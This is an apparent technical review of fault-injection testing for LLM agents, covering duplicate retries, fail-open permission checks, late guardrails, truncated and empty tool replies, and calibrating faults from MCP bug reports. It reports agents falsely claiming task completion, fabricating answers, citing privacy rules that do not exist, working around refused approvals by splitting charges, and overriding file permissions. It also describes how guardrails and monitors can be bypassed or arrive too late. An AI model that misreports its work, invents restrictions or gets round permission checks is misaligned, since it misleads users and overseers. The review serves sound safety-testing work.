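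A misleading label on an invalid key can still keep a model from reusing the valid one. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when an extra, invalid key had the label "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time.

The scaffold can also cause duplicate effects before the model can respond, because many network clients automatically retry after a timeout. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Fixed-output replay can catch this fault.

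Other scaffold changes need a live model to test. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the external state before a retry reduced duplicates in every setting tested. Li tried the same idea with four models, and only the weakest improved. A more elaborate guard made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late actions. The model was told that the guard would verify any repeated request, and it then asked a human for help in 3% of these episodes instead of 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the guard could not detect a request still in progress either.

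The agent's final report is almost useless for detecting these failures. In 90% of episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Counting duplicates at the target is far better, but it misses unjustified retries that do no harm, as when the original request never arrived and the retry produces the one correct charge. Liu and colleagues catch these cases by replaying a single decision against all three possible states of the outside world. With the "Candidate recovery key" label, 11 of 41 apparently perfect outcomes came from retries that the available evidence did not justify.

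### Delayed and failed permission checks

A permission check is often a call to another service or model, so its reply can also arrive late, get lost or be wrong. Suppose any charge above $50 needs approval from a policy service, and the service doesn't reply to a request to approve an $80 charge. The scaffold sends the charge only if it fails open, meaning that it treats a missing reply as approval.

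Fail-open code is common. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 popular open-source agents and found that 30 had at least one place where they should have rejected an invalid model reply but instead accepted a default or passed the failure on as a normal result. Not all of these places concern permissions, and the researchers judged only 23 of the 146 instances exploitable. But one optional policy check approved a tool call whenever the reviewing model returned nothing, returned something unreadable or could not be reached. Two later guards would have blocked the call if the check had raised an error, but the check returned an ordinary approval, so they didn't block it. The researchers found this by analysing the code, and injecting an outage of the reviewing model should expose it too.

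A guardrail can reach the correct verdict too late to stop an action. OpenAI's developer documentation describes blocking guardrails, which finish before the agent starts, and parallel ones, which run alongside it to save time. A tester could delay a parallel guardrail by a minute to see whether the agent can send an $80 charge before the refusal arrives. Separate tool guardrails run before each call and can reject it, so the same delay there should only hold the charge until the check finishes.

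Developers have an incentive not to check every call before it runs, because the checks slow the agent. The guardrail in *SAFETY SENTRY* added 1.57 seconds to each step, or 42% of the agent's own time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its guardrail just before the agent's final reply, partly to avoid a noticeable slowdown. At that point the guardrail can still stop a misleading message to the user, but it is too late to prevent the customer's payment.

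An approval that arrives quickly may still be out of date when the agent acts on it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system's state can change between the check and the write. The policy service might approve the charge while the invoice is unpaid, and a colleague might then collect the money before the agent does. A tester can reproduce this by changing the invoice between the approval and the charge.

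*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a benchmark of 275 traces from five multi-agent applications. Of these, 250 contain one of ten faults and 25 contain none. The benchmark delays replies from tools and other agents by about 15 seconds, but it doesn't delay guardrail verdicts. Its guardrail fault replaces the verdict with a forced "pass".

Language models then tried to identify each fault from its trace. DeepSeek-v4-pro listed the correct fault among its three best guesses in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had failed, but in only 1 of 25 where a guardrail had been bypassed, and no other model did better. Comparing the trace with a fault-free run of the same task didn't help. A forced approval looks the same as a real one unless the reader knows what the policy should have blocked.

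Zhang and colleagues' explanation for that last result points to a problem with the fault. They define it as letting through a request that the guardrail should block, but they also say that the working guardrail passes benign inputs. If the request was harmless, the forced approval changed nothing, and no safety failure could follow. A useful test must use a request that the working guardrail blocks.

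Tests also need to confirm that the guardrail runs at all. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a live agent system, reports that 67 checks had silently executed empty strings for months. The system's developers now inject violations to see whether the checks catch them.

None of these studies measured how often a delayed or failed permission check leads a live agent to cause a forbidden effect. Xu counted unauthorised effects, but used recorded model outputs and tested invalid permissions rather than slow or broken checks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) injects failures to test an authorisation rule for a coding agent's file writes, but uses cases constructed to isolate the rule.

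A test based on the payment example could fill the gap. The user asks for the $80 charge, and in the control runs the policy service refuses it promptly. In the other runs, the refusal arrives after the scaffold's time limit or never arrives. The oracle counts charges in the payment service's own records.

The model has to run live even if the scaffold fails closed, because a blocked agent may look for another way to make the payment, such as splitting it into two $40 charges that need no approval. *AgentCheck* (2026), a fault-injection tool for agents, has a suitable criterion for refused permission. The agent passes only if it reports the refusal and attempts no workaround.

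## Truncated and empty responses that look valid

A truncated reply can arrive on time and, unlike a timeout, give the agent no sign that anything is missing. Suppose a support agent has to delete a customer's account and first looks up the account's status. The full record reads: "Owner confirmed the request. Deletion permitted. Exception: keep billing records, under legal hold until 30 June." If the lookup crashes, the scaffold reports an error, and the agent tries again before deleting anything. If the reply stops after "Deletion permitted", the agent receives two complete sentences that clearly permit deletion, so it deletes the billing records along with everything else.

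A truncated response that looks like a success is a silent fault because nothing in it shows that data is missing. Empty lists, null values and missing fields are faults of the same kind. So are results that are complete but false, though for these it also matters whether the agent had any evidence that they were false.

An explicit error can also look like valid data by the time it reaches the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a live agent system in which a logging bug saved an error page to a cache as if it were data. The model then wrote the user a digest about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened.

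### Fragments, empty results and refusals compared

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, changed only the content of a faulty reply and kept the task, the tool and the injection point the same. They ran 27 tasks three times with each of four models, which gives 324 runs per row:

| Tool's reply | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
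| Misleading fragment | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures barely changed. The refusal helped because it led agents to look for another source, which every task had, and more of them found the right answer. Many agents that received a fragment stopped looking. One agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, although this agent had added up its rows correctly.

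In their main experiment, which covered nine fault types and 2,100 faulty runs, fragments led to the most wrong answers (38.3%). The true effect is probably larger, because the fault never occurred in 17 of the 324 fragment runs and changed nothing in another 84. If every wrong answer came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate in those runs would be 56%. The models were fairly weak by late 2026 standards, but even the best of them, DeepSeek-V4, gave a wrong answer in 27% of its fragment runs.

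Telling the agents to report missing data and never invent a value made no difference in fragment runs (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). A stronger model that monitored the agents also did little, because it intervened only after an error had appeared. It did not intervene at all in 224 of 324 fragment runs.

The results in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to contradict this. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, and made every tool reply unusable. When the reply indicated an error, the model never answered dishonestly under their standard prompt. When the reply indicated success, the share of dishonest answers reached 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]", though some of those answers may simply have repeated the placeholder. Truncated replies led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the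 time, the lowest rate of the six silent faults.

The difference probably depends on what text remains after the cut. Sethi and colleagues always cut the reply before the requested value, so the model could detect that the value was missing. But a model can still compute a total from a list that has lost half its rows, or carry out a deletion after reading a reply cut to "Deletion permitted". "Truncation" is therefore too broad a label for a test result. Testers need to record where the cut fell and whether the remaining text could pass as a complete answer.

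This also limits how well a simple remedy works. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The model can write "FAILED" when it finds no usable value, but in the deletion example it would probably write "OK". The problem is easier to handle when the scaffold itself shortens long tool results, because it can record how much it removed and add a notice.

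### AgentChaos

The model's responses also travel over a network and can arrive incomplete. Tan, Sun and colleagues built AgentChaos to test how agent systems handle this, and described it in a paper accepted for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. The tool patches the program's HTTP client to alter responses before the agent system receives them, so the agent's code stays the same. AgentChaosBench, the set of traces that Zhang and colleagues used to test fault diagnosis, is a separate project.

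AgentChaos has 65 fault configurations, according to its *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. Forty-eight of them are built from six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty response, truncation at 30% of the response's length, garbled characters, and JSON or HTML in place of the expected format. Each fault can hit either the text or the tool call, and it can occur once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls, or on every call. Another nine configurations vary the fault's position in the run, and the last eight are "compound scenarios", such as a delay followed by an error response.

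Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four models. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the project's code repository, explains that they rebuilt all five systems on one framework and dropped any task in which the fault had not triggered. The table shows how many percentage points each system lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, averaged over the fault configurations:

| System | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Seed-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
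|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | 49.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| EvoMAC | 23.5 | 18.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| AutoGen | 21.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 15.4 |
| MAD | 18.3 | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 |

MapCoder passes work in a fixed order from planner to coder to debugger, so a damaged plan reaches every later step. It lost the most with every model. According to the project page, the ranking of systems is identical for all four models, but in the table EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the others. The evidence supports a warning about rigid pipelines but few other conclusions about architecture.

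Truncation did the most damage of the basic faults and was the hardest to identify afterwards. Methods that tried to name the fault from the trace got truncation right in only 4.3% of cases, although the best method was right about half the time overall. If the methods were choosing among the six basic faults, random guessing would have scored about 17%, so they consistently misclassified truncation as something else. The project page reports that developers make a similar mistake and blame the model's ability. They may then replace the model and leave the fault in place.

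The comparison with crashes probably understates the harm of truncation. In a sample trace on the AgentChaos package page, the injected server error reaches the agent as ordinary response text that begins "[API ERROR] HTTP 500". Retry code that checks for a real error status may not react to that text. If the experiments delivered errors this way, real crashes would do less harm than the simulated ones, and truncation would be more harmful than crashes by a wider margin than the results show.

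Faults in the text did more harm than faults in tool calls. This makes sense because a tool call is structured data, so a truncated one usually fails to parse and raises an error, while a truncated paragraph raises none.

Faults on every call lowered scores by up to 62 points, a single early fault in a pipeline by up to 84, and compound faults by up to 86. The first two figures can't describe the same fault, since a fault on every call also affects the early call. The 62 is probably an average over several fault types. Single faults are more interesting for a safety test because an agent that loses one paragraph can still act on the rest, while one that receives only fragments will soon be unable to do anything.

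One compound fault truncates the text and sets the response's `finish_reason` field to "length", the value that model providers use when a response reaches its token limit. A scaffold that reads this field can discard the fragment and ask again, so testers should set it to the value that the real failure would produce. Otherwise, the test either misses a working defence or shows one that the scaffold wouldn't have in practice.

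The fifth system, Mini-SE, is a single coding agent with tools, and it lost only 0.87 points. It can reread a file or rerun a test after a bad response more freely than the other systems can. But Tan and colleagues tested it only on SWE-bench Pro, a set of much harder software tasks, and an agent that solves few tasks without faults can lose only a few points. The small loss is also weak evidence of safety. A coding agent could delete the wrong directory after a truncated response, then restore enough of the project to pass the tests and lose no points.

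### Empty results

An empty result is ambiguous even when nothing has broken. It may mean that no record matches, or that the lookup failed. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models 30 routine requests and 12 simulated business tools, such as an account ledger and a medical records system. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, all old by now. Every tool reply had a success status and one of four silent faults:

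- an empty list;
- a null value where the data should be;
- an unexplained error code in place of the data;
- a single record that contained only its ID.

In 396 usable runs, agents admitted a technical failure 43.2% of the time. Singh classes 56.6% of the answers as fabrications, but this very broad category includes the reply that "there is no profile data available" for a user. That reply may be correct after an empty list, because a working database also returns an empty list when the user doesn't exist. The figure is better evidence of how readily agents treat an empty reply as a valid result than of how often they invent data.

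Live services produce the same ambiguity without fault injection. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) sent slightly wrong requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. A people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with a success status both times. Twelve models working with services like this noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they told the user that something did not exist when it did.

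A filter that the service ignores can be worse than an empty result. When Li and colleagues wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the filter and returned 160,884 people. An agent with permission to email staff at companies of that size could then email more than 100,000 people it had no permission to contact. Li and colleagues examined only what the agents told the user, so they didn't measure effects of this kind.

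The services returned an error for a bad value in all 111 cases where a machine could check the field's rule, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only a written description gave the rule. Adding the list of accepted values to the tool's formal definition reduced one such silent failure from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. Developers can often turn a silent fault into a visible error this way, without changing the model.

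### Safety restrictions that do not exist

Singh was mainly interested in a different reaction, in which the agent explains the missing data by citing a privacy or security rule that nobody has set. With a neutral prompt, Singh counted one case in 396 runs, in which the agent blamed the limits of its functions, not a policy. Singh then added a standard instruction to prioritise privacy and not to share confidential information. False restrictions rose to 15 of 380 runs, or 3.95% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%). Singh describes this as a 15.6-fold increase, but the baseline for that ratio is a single case.

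Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, and none involved financial or stock data. A model instructed to protect confidential information might well refuse to share a medical record even if the tool had returned it. Singh did not test the model with working tools, so it is unclear whether it was reacting to the fault or was simply overcautious. Repeating the 30 requests with the same instruction and intact data would settle this.

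Sethi and colleagues also found few false restrictions, in at most 1.74% of answers. They warn that a judge without information about what a tool offers will overcount false restrictions. On requests that went beyond the tool's stated purpose, a human annotator confirmed none of the ten that their automatic judge reported.

A rate of 4% would still matter in a hospital. In one of Singh's runs, the user asked for a patient's allergy history, and the agent replied that it could not access it "due to privacy and security protocols". A doctor who reads this will look for somebody to authorise access, although authorisation would not fix the failed lookup, and may have to prescribe before finding out. If the agent had said that the lookup failed, the doctor would have gone to the paper file or the IT desk.

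The false explanation also misleads the people responsible for safety. In the logs, a broken tool looks like a working guardrail, so nobody repairs it. If enough users complain, the operator may relax a privacy rule that blocked nothing in these cases but does protect patients in others. A safety test that counts every refusal as a good outcome will score a refusal caused by a broken lookup as a success.

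Singh suggests flagging any run in which an empty tool result is followed by words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". The filter raised no false alarms in the 396 neutral runs, but it missed the one case among them. If the scaffold enforces its restrictions in code, a tester can do better by logging every block. When an agent cites a restriction with no matching block in the log, the explanation needs checking.

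### Two small benchmarks

*AgentCheck* allows a direct comparison of loud and silent faults. It records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with one tool response changed. It has 12 fault types with ten scenarios each, and its developers tested five combinations of model and scaffold. The table adds up their results:

| Fault | Passes out of 50 | Range per agent, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
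| Timeout | 43 | 3–10 |
| Server error | 47 | 8–10 |
| Permission denied | 44 | 5–10 |
| Renamed or missing field | 50 | 10 |
| Outdated value | 25 | 4–6 |
| Contradictory results | 26 | 3–7 |
| Answer to a different question | 23 | 1–8 |
| Empty result without an error | 21 | 1–9 |
| Hidden instruction in a result | 50 | 10 |
| Hidden instruction in a tool description | 46 | 9–10 |
| False claim in a result | 49 | 9–10 |
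| Instruction to send data to an attacker | 39 | 7–8 |

Agents handled the silent data faults in the middle of the table about half as well as the tool errors at the top. They did worst on empty results. No scenario tests truncation. Automatic retries raised the number of passes for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest agent, from 3 to 10 on timeouts but only from 1 to 2 on empty results.

With only ten scenarios, a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. All five agents faced the same ten scenarios, so the totals out of 50 are less reliable than totals from 50 separate scenarios would be. *AgentCheck* gives two sets of results for Llama without mitigation, and they differ by three passes on server errors (8 and 5). The order of faults within the loud and silent groups therefore means little. The gap between the two groups is too large to be noise of this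 size, although some of it could come from how the developers wrote the scenarios.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found that partial tool responses had almost no effect on agents doing tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. The agents passed 97.5% of episodes with partial responses, 98.75% with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits. With 80 episodes per fault, those rates correspond to two, one and five failures. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but even the largest difference, four failures, could easily be chance.

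The mild result for partial responses has at least two possible explanations besides robust agents. First, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of a fault at the tested setting, and scheduling tasks took only about two calls, so roughly two-thirds of those episodes would have contained no fault. Second, Gupta's pseudocode returns an error message for any fault classed as recoverable, and the list of faults puts partial responses in that class. If the code worked that way, the agents received an error message instead of a fragment. However, a note beside the results describes altered data, so it is unclear which they received.

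### Counting forbidden effects

Almost none of these studies counted forbidden effects. AgentChaos and *ReliabilityBench* measured task success. Singh, Sethi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Kaynar and colleagues graded the agent's answer. *AgentCheck* comes closest by checking whether an agent contacts an attacker's address, and agents failed that check in 11 of 50 runs. But the fault in that test is an attack, and for empty results *AgentCheck* checks only whether the agent treated the empty result as an answer.

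A task-success oracle can count a safety failure as a success. In the deletion example, the task is to delete the account, and after the truncated reply the account is gone. Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on 24 tasks in which the operating system refused access to a file. They first stopped agents from changing the file's permissions, and when they then allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, which is fair in a sandbox where they had allowed the change. On a company's server, an agent that overrides a refusal this way may be committing the violation that a safety test should catch.

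A better oracle for the deletion task makes two checks in the database: the account must be gone, and the billing records must be unchanged. Four versions of the lookup reply would then show what caused any loss:

1. the full record;
2. the record without its last sentence, which contains the exception;
3. the record without a harmless sentence of similar length;
4. the record without the exception, but with a notice that text is missing.

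Comparing the second and third versions separates the effect of losing the exception from the effect of shortening the reply. The fourth version tests whether a notice from the scaffold is enough to make the agent look again. Deleting the billing records in the second version is a safety failure even though the agent did not disobey any instruction it could read, as it is when a rule is lost in compaction.

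*ReliabilityBench* would be easy to convert. One of its tasks is to book the cheapest flight for a passenger, Bob, and its oracle checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on the right flight. An agent would pass even if it received a partial reply, booked the wrong flight and then booked the right one as well. Each task stores its whole state in one small data structure, so the oracle could also check that nothing else has changed, apart from a short list of permitted side effects such as a temporary hold.

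AgentChaos needs different tasks because short programming problems give the agent no forbidden action to take. Its injector could run unchanged on tasks like those in FORGE-BENCH, which do include one. It could also truncate compaction summaries, since these are also model responses. If a summary lists the user's constraints near the end, a cut at 30% removes them and leaves a fluent description of the task.

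## Choosing faults from real incident reports

Testers chose the faults in all of these experiments. An agent that fails when a response stops at 30% of its length, or when a payment goes through 90 seconds late, may never encounter either fault in use. Its developer can object that the test found a problem that doesn't exist. Passing the test is also weak evidence of safety if the agent's real tools fail in other ways.

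### How older research judged realism

Fault-injection researchers call an injected fault representative if it resembles the faults that occur in real systems. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of injecting bugs into the cloud software OpenStack, lists five factors that representativeness depends on: the change itself, its location, the conditions that activate it, the context, and the failure that follows. For an agent, the context includes the conversation in which the fault occurs. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes its conversations from real users.

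*Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (Natella, 2011) introduces a way to measure how representative injected code bugs are. Users only encounter the bugs that developers miss, so an injected bug that the developers' own tests would easily catch is unrealistic. Natella inserted 76,416 bugs, one at a time, into the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL and into RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. Natella then ran 50 of the developers' tests on each faulty version and counted a bug as unrepresentative if it made more than half of them fail.

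*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports that 15% of injected bugs were unrepresentative in MySQL, 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS, even though all of them belonged to types that are common in released software. A bug's location affected whether it would escape the tests, but its type made no measurable difference. The paper therefore proposes an automatic filter that removes unrepresentative bugs before a campaign begins.

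This criterion identifies bugs that could survive testing, but they may not occur in practice. In *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) started from errors that had occurred. Their tool, PHOEBE, monitors system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. They ran an email server for 24 hours, recorded which calls failed and with what error, and then injected the same errors more often.

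One error, in a call that coordinates the program's threads, had affected at most about 0.007% of those calls. PHOEBE raised the rate to 5%, and the server crashed in a third of the checks. When Zhang and colleagues injected randomly chosen errors into half of the same calls, the server did not crash. The comparison shows that random injection can miss a weakness that a real error exposes, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of realistic errors because the error rates also differed.

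Zhang and colleagues also argue that random injection causes false alarms, because some of its errors cannot occur in production. A day of monitoring is too short to establish that an error cannot occur, since one that occurs about once a month has a 97% chance of being absent on any given day. Ignoring such an error may be reasonable for a download program, but not for an agent that makes payments.

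Few testers can monitor other people's tools in this way, but many bug reports are public. *IBIR* (2020) had already used them to guide fault injection into ordinary programs.

### MCP-Injector

MCP-Injector applies this idea to agents. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, a team that includes Natella, describe it in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, published in October 2026. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), separate programs called servers provide the tools. MCP-Injector sits between the agent and the servers, where it can alter, delay or withhold a reply. The team derived its mix of faults in four steps:

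1. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers from two online directories.
2. They took up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each repository, combined related items into discussion threads, and filtered these down to 57,240.
3. GPT-4o assigned each thread a failure mode and a type of persistence. It judged that 42,411 threads did not describe a failure.
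4. They discarded the unclear cases and counted the remaining 13,824 threads. Each combination's share of that total became the probability that MCP-Injector selects it.

The six failure modes have very unequal weights:

| Failure mode | What MCP-Injector does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words or values | 13.7% |
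| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Replies 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Makes small changes to about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

The two timing faults, silent drops and delayed responses, add up to 9.7%. The weights for persistence are even more uneven. Permanent faults, which recur on every call until somebody fixes them, make up 91.3% of the weight. Intermittent faults, which come and go, make up 8.0%, and transient faults, which soon disappear without repair, make up 0.75%.

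Two researchers independently labelled 117 threads to check the classification. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the sample contained at most five threads from each category, so it included only five of the 9,075 threads that GPT-4o had labelled as permanent explicit errors and five of the 42,411 that it had labelled as no failure. If 5% of the threads labelled as no failure did describe one, the mix would be missing about 2,100 failures.

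Iannillo and colleagues tested two models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks, each with the tools of one server. They ran the models in three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the agent supplied with the benchmark MCP-Bench. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without MCP-Injector, three times with it connected but injecting nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored the results.

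Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model was no more fault-tolerant. It finished 91.1% of its fault-injected runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one, and retained about the same share of its fault-free score. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than this evidence supports, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models' retained shares extends almost 40 percentage points in either direction. Both are also open-weight models that are small by late-2026 standards, so the result is a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform under faults.

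The evidence about frameworks is weak too. LangChain agents lost the least, but they made fewer tool calls than the MCP-Bench agents and so encountered fewer faults.

None of the scores counts forbidden effects, and some of them penalise safe behaviour. One agent admitted that a map search had failed and offered to try another approach, but received zero on every measure. Another did unit conversions from memory without ever calling its conversion tool, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore shows that task performance fell, but it is almost no evidence about safety.

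### Limits of the calibration

Developers tend to report persistent faults that they can reproduce. A network error that disappears on the next attempt rarely leads to a bug report, which probably explains why only 104 threads describe transient faults. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), which describes an earlier, uncalibrated tool from the same line of research, states that most incidents in production are transient. It gives no data for this claim, but if the claim is even roughly right, MCP-Injector's mix nearly reverses the real proportions of transient and persistent faults.

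Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias and call their mix a "stress profile". They note that 61.4% of the software faults in a set of NASA missions were consistently reproducible. That figure supports a majority of faults being persistent, but not a share as high as 91.3%. Silent faults are probably under-reported as well, because somebody has to notice a wrong result before reporting it.

The weights also measure each fault's share of reports, not how often it occurs in operation. One thread may describe a fault that affected a single user once, and another a fault that stopped every user for a week, but both threads count equally. The data don't include the number of successful calls, so a developer can't use them to predict whether a tool will fail once in ten calls or once in ten thousand.

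Several settings have no basis in the reports at all. The team chose a 30-second delay because it is half the connection's 60-second timeout, and set the amount of corruption by hand so that minor mistakes and incorrect outputs would remain distinct. For intermittent faults, they calculated the probability $a$ that a call fails from the number of reports:

$$a = 0.3 \times \frac{\text{intermittent reports}}{\text{permanent reports}}$$

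The 0.3 is another manual choice. It is also the probability, after each call, that MCP-Injector drops the fault and selects a new one. For explicit errors, the formula gives 0.3 × 669 / 9,075, or 2.2%. But the number of permanent faults reported doesn't affect how often an intermittent fault occurs. A tool that fails on every second call has a failure rate of 50% however many other tools are permanently broken. The typical run with faults made only two tool calls, so intermittent faults hardly ever occurred. They have 8.0% of the weight but account for only 6 of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector introduced.

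Permanent faults, by contrast, were probably too severe. MCP-Injector selects a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent one affects every later call to every tool. A bug report often concerns a single tool or a particular kind of request, but most agents in the experiment lost proper use of all their tools at once. Much of the fall in the score therefore reflects how little of these tasks an agent can do without tools. By Natella's criterion, a developer would catch such a fault in the first trial, although a service can also break completely after the agent's release.

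The mix leaves out truncated and partial replies, even though misleading fragments caused the most wrong answers in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues. It also leaves out faults in the action itself, because MCP-Injector alters only the exchange between agent and server. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) reports 833 manually confirmed faults in a subset of the same repositories. One of its examples is a server that accepts a configuration setting but does not enforce it. If that setting limits which files a tool may delete, an agent could delete a protected file and receive a normal reply.

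These taxonomies are better evidence of which faults exist than of how common they are. Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 55 developers, who had on average experienced faults from 20 of the 27 subcategories. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) derived a separate taxonomy from 407 issues, and its survey confirmed that every MCP-specific category occurs in practice. A tester can safely use these lists to choose candidate faults for injection, but would need operational data to weight them.

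### Weighting by frequency or severity

Even if the weights perfectly matched how often each fault occurs in practice, safety tests would include few runs with rare faults, which may have the worst effects.

Such a mix can include too few runs of a harmful fault, as ChaosLLM's results illustrate. ChaosLLM tested each of five faults in 45 runs across three OpenAI models and five simple tasks. Slow replies caused no wrong answers. Slightly altered results, such as a number changed by a small amount, led to a wrong answer without any warning in 24 of the 45 runs. The closest fault in MCP-Injector is the minor mistake, which has a weight of 1.4%, so a campaign of 450 faulty runs would include it about six times. Even if all six runs ended well, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%.

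The weights can also change an agent's overall score. *AgentCheck* gives every fault type the same number of scenarios, and the agents it tested passed 92% of those with tool errors but only 48% of those with silent data faults. The equally weighted average is 70%. With weights close to MCP-Injector's, about 81% for errors and timing faults and 19% for silent faults, the average rises to 84%.

A tester can resolve much of this conflict by separating two decisions: how many runs each fault gets, and how much its result counts. Suppose that fault $i$ occurs in a share $w_i$ of real runs and leads to a forbidden effect with probability $q_i$. If faults occur one at a time, their total contribution to the rate of forbidden effects is:

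$$P = \sum_i w_i q_i$$

The tester can run each fault as many times as needed to estimate $q_i$, then weight each estimate by the fault's real frequency. This gives rare faults enough runs without inflating the final rate.

Testing faults in proportion to how often they occur can undersample the ones that cause the most failures. For the strongest models, Li reports duplicate rates of 0.5% after a lost reply and 56% after a late action. If lost replies were 50 times as common as late actions, 5,000 lost replies would cause 25 duplicates, while the corresponding 100 late actions would cause 56. A campaign of 510 runs that matched these frequencies would include only ten late actions.

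The final estimate is only as accurate as the fault frequencies used to weight it. Natella recounts an older study of a file cache (a temporary store for data on its way to disk) designed to survive operating-system crashes. The estimated chance that a crash would corrupt data on disk was 1.08% when all fault types were weighted equally, 0.18% with weights from fault records for IBM's MVS operating system, and 1.25% with weights from a Tandem system. The margins of error are wide, but a designer who used the MVS weights for a machine with the Tandem system's mix of faults could have underestimated the risk sevenfold.

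Weighting faults by frequency is right for questions about ordinary operation, such as how often customers will see a failed task or which of two frameworks will lose fewer tasks. The frequencies should come from the agent's own logs, which record successful calls as well as failed ones. Without these logs, publishing the result for each fault separately is better than combining the results using weights taken from other sources.

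Testers should set the number of runs by severity when an effect is irreversible, or when the test is meant to show whether a safeguard can fail at all. They start with the forbidden effect, such as charging twice or deleting records under legal hold, and work back to the faults that could cause it. Each fault then gets enough runs to detect an unacceptable failure rate, even if the fault is rare.

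Natella describes a medical example of this approach. A brain surgery program controlled the electric current in a coil that moved a small object through the patient's brain. Researchers forced errors into the program's data without considering how likely each error was. At one line of code, only 48% of the injected errors had an acceptable outcome. The program checked that the current was within safe limits, but then converted the value and sent it to the hardware without checking it again. Moving the check to after the conversion fixed the problem. The 48% can't be used to estimate how many operations would have gone wrong, but the fix was worth making either way.

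A test weighted by severity still needs to use faults that can happen, or developers will have good reason to ignore its results. PHOEBE makes a sensible compromise by taking types of fault from real incidents and injecting them far more often than they occur. One credible report is enough reason to include a fault. The 13,824 threads behind MCP-Injector include only one transient delayed response, so at its calibrated weight the tool would select that fault about once in 14,000 draws. An agent that makes payments should be tested with this kind of delay a few hundred times.

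## Did the agent have the evidence to notice the fault?

A failed test is ambiguous even when the injected fault is realistic. An agent that acts on a false tool reply may have overlooked a contradiction in its own context, or it may never have seen one. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes these cases.

In one example, a user asks an agent at a simulated airline to change a flight. The test suppresses the update, so the stored reservation stays the same, but the tool still returns `status: success`. In one run, the agent tells the user that it has changed the flight, then opens the reservation and finds the old flight. In another run, the agent opens the reservation before making the same false claim. A test that records only the claim treats the two runs as equal, although only the second agent had already read the record that contradicted it.

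### The order of events

He and colleagues locate three moments in each run:

- **Delivery of the fault ($T_F$):** the step at which the false reply enters the agent's context.
- **Arrival of counterevidence ($T_E$):** the first step at which the context contains enough reliable information to contradict the false reply. If this never happens, $T_E = \infty$.
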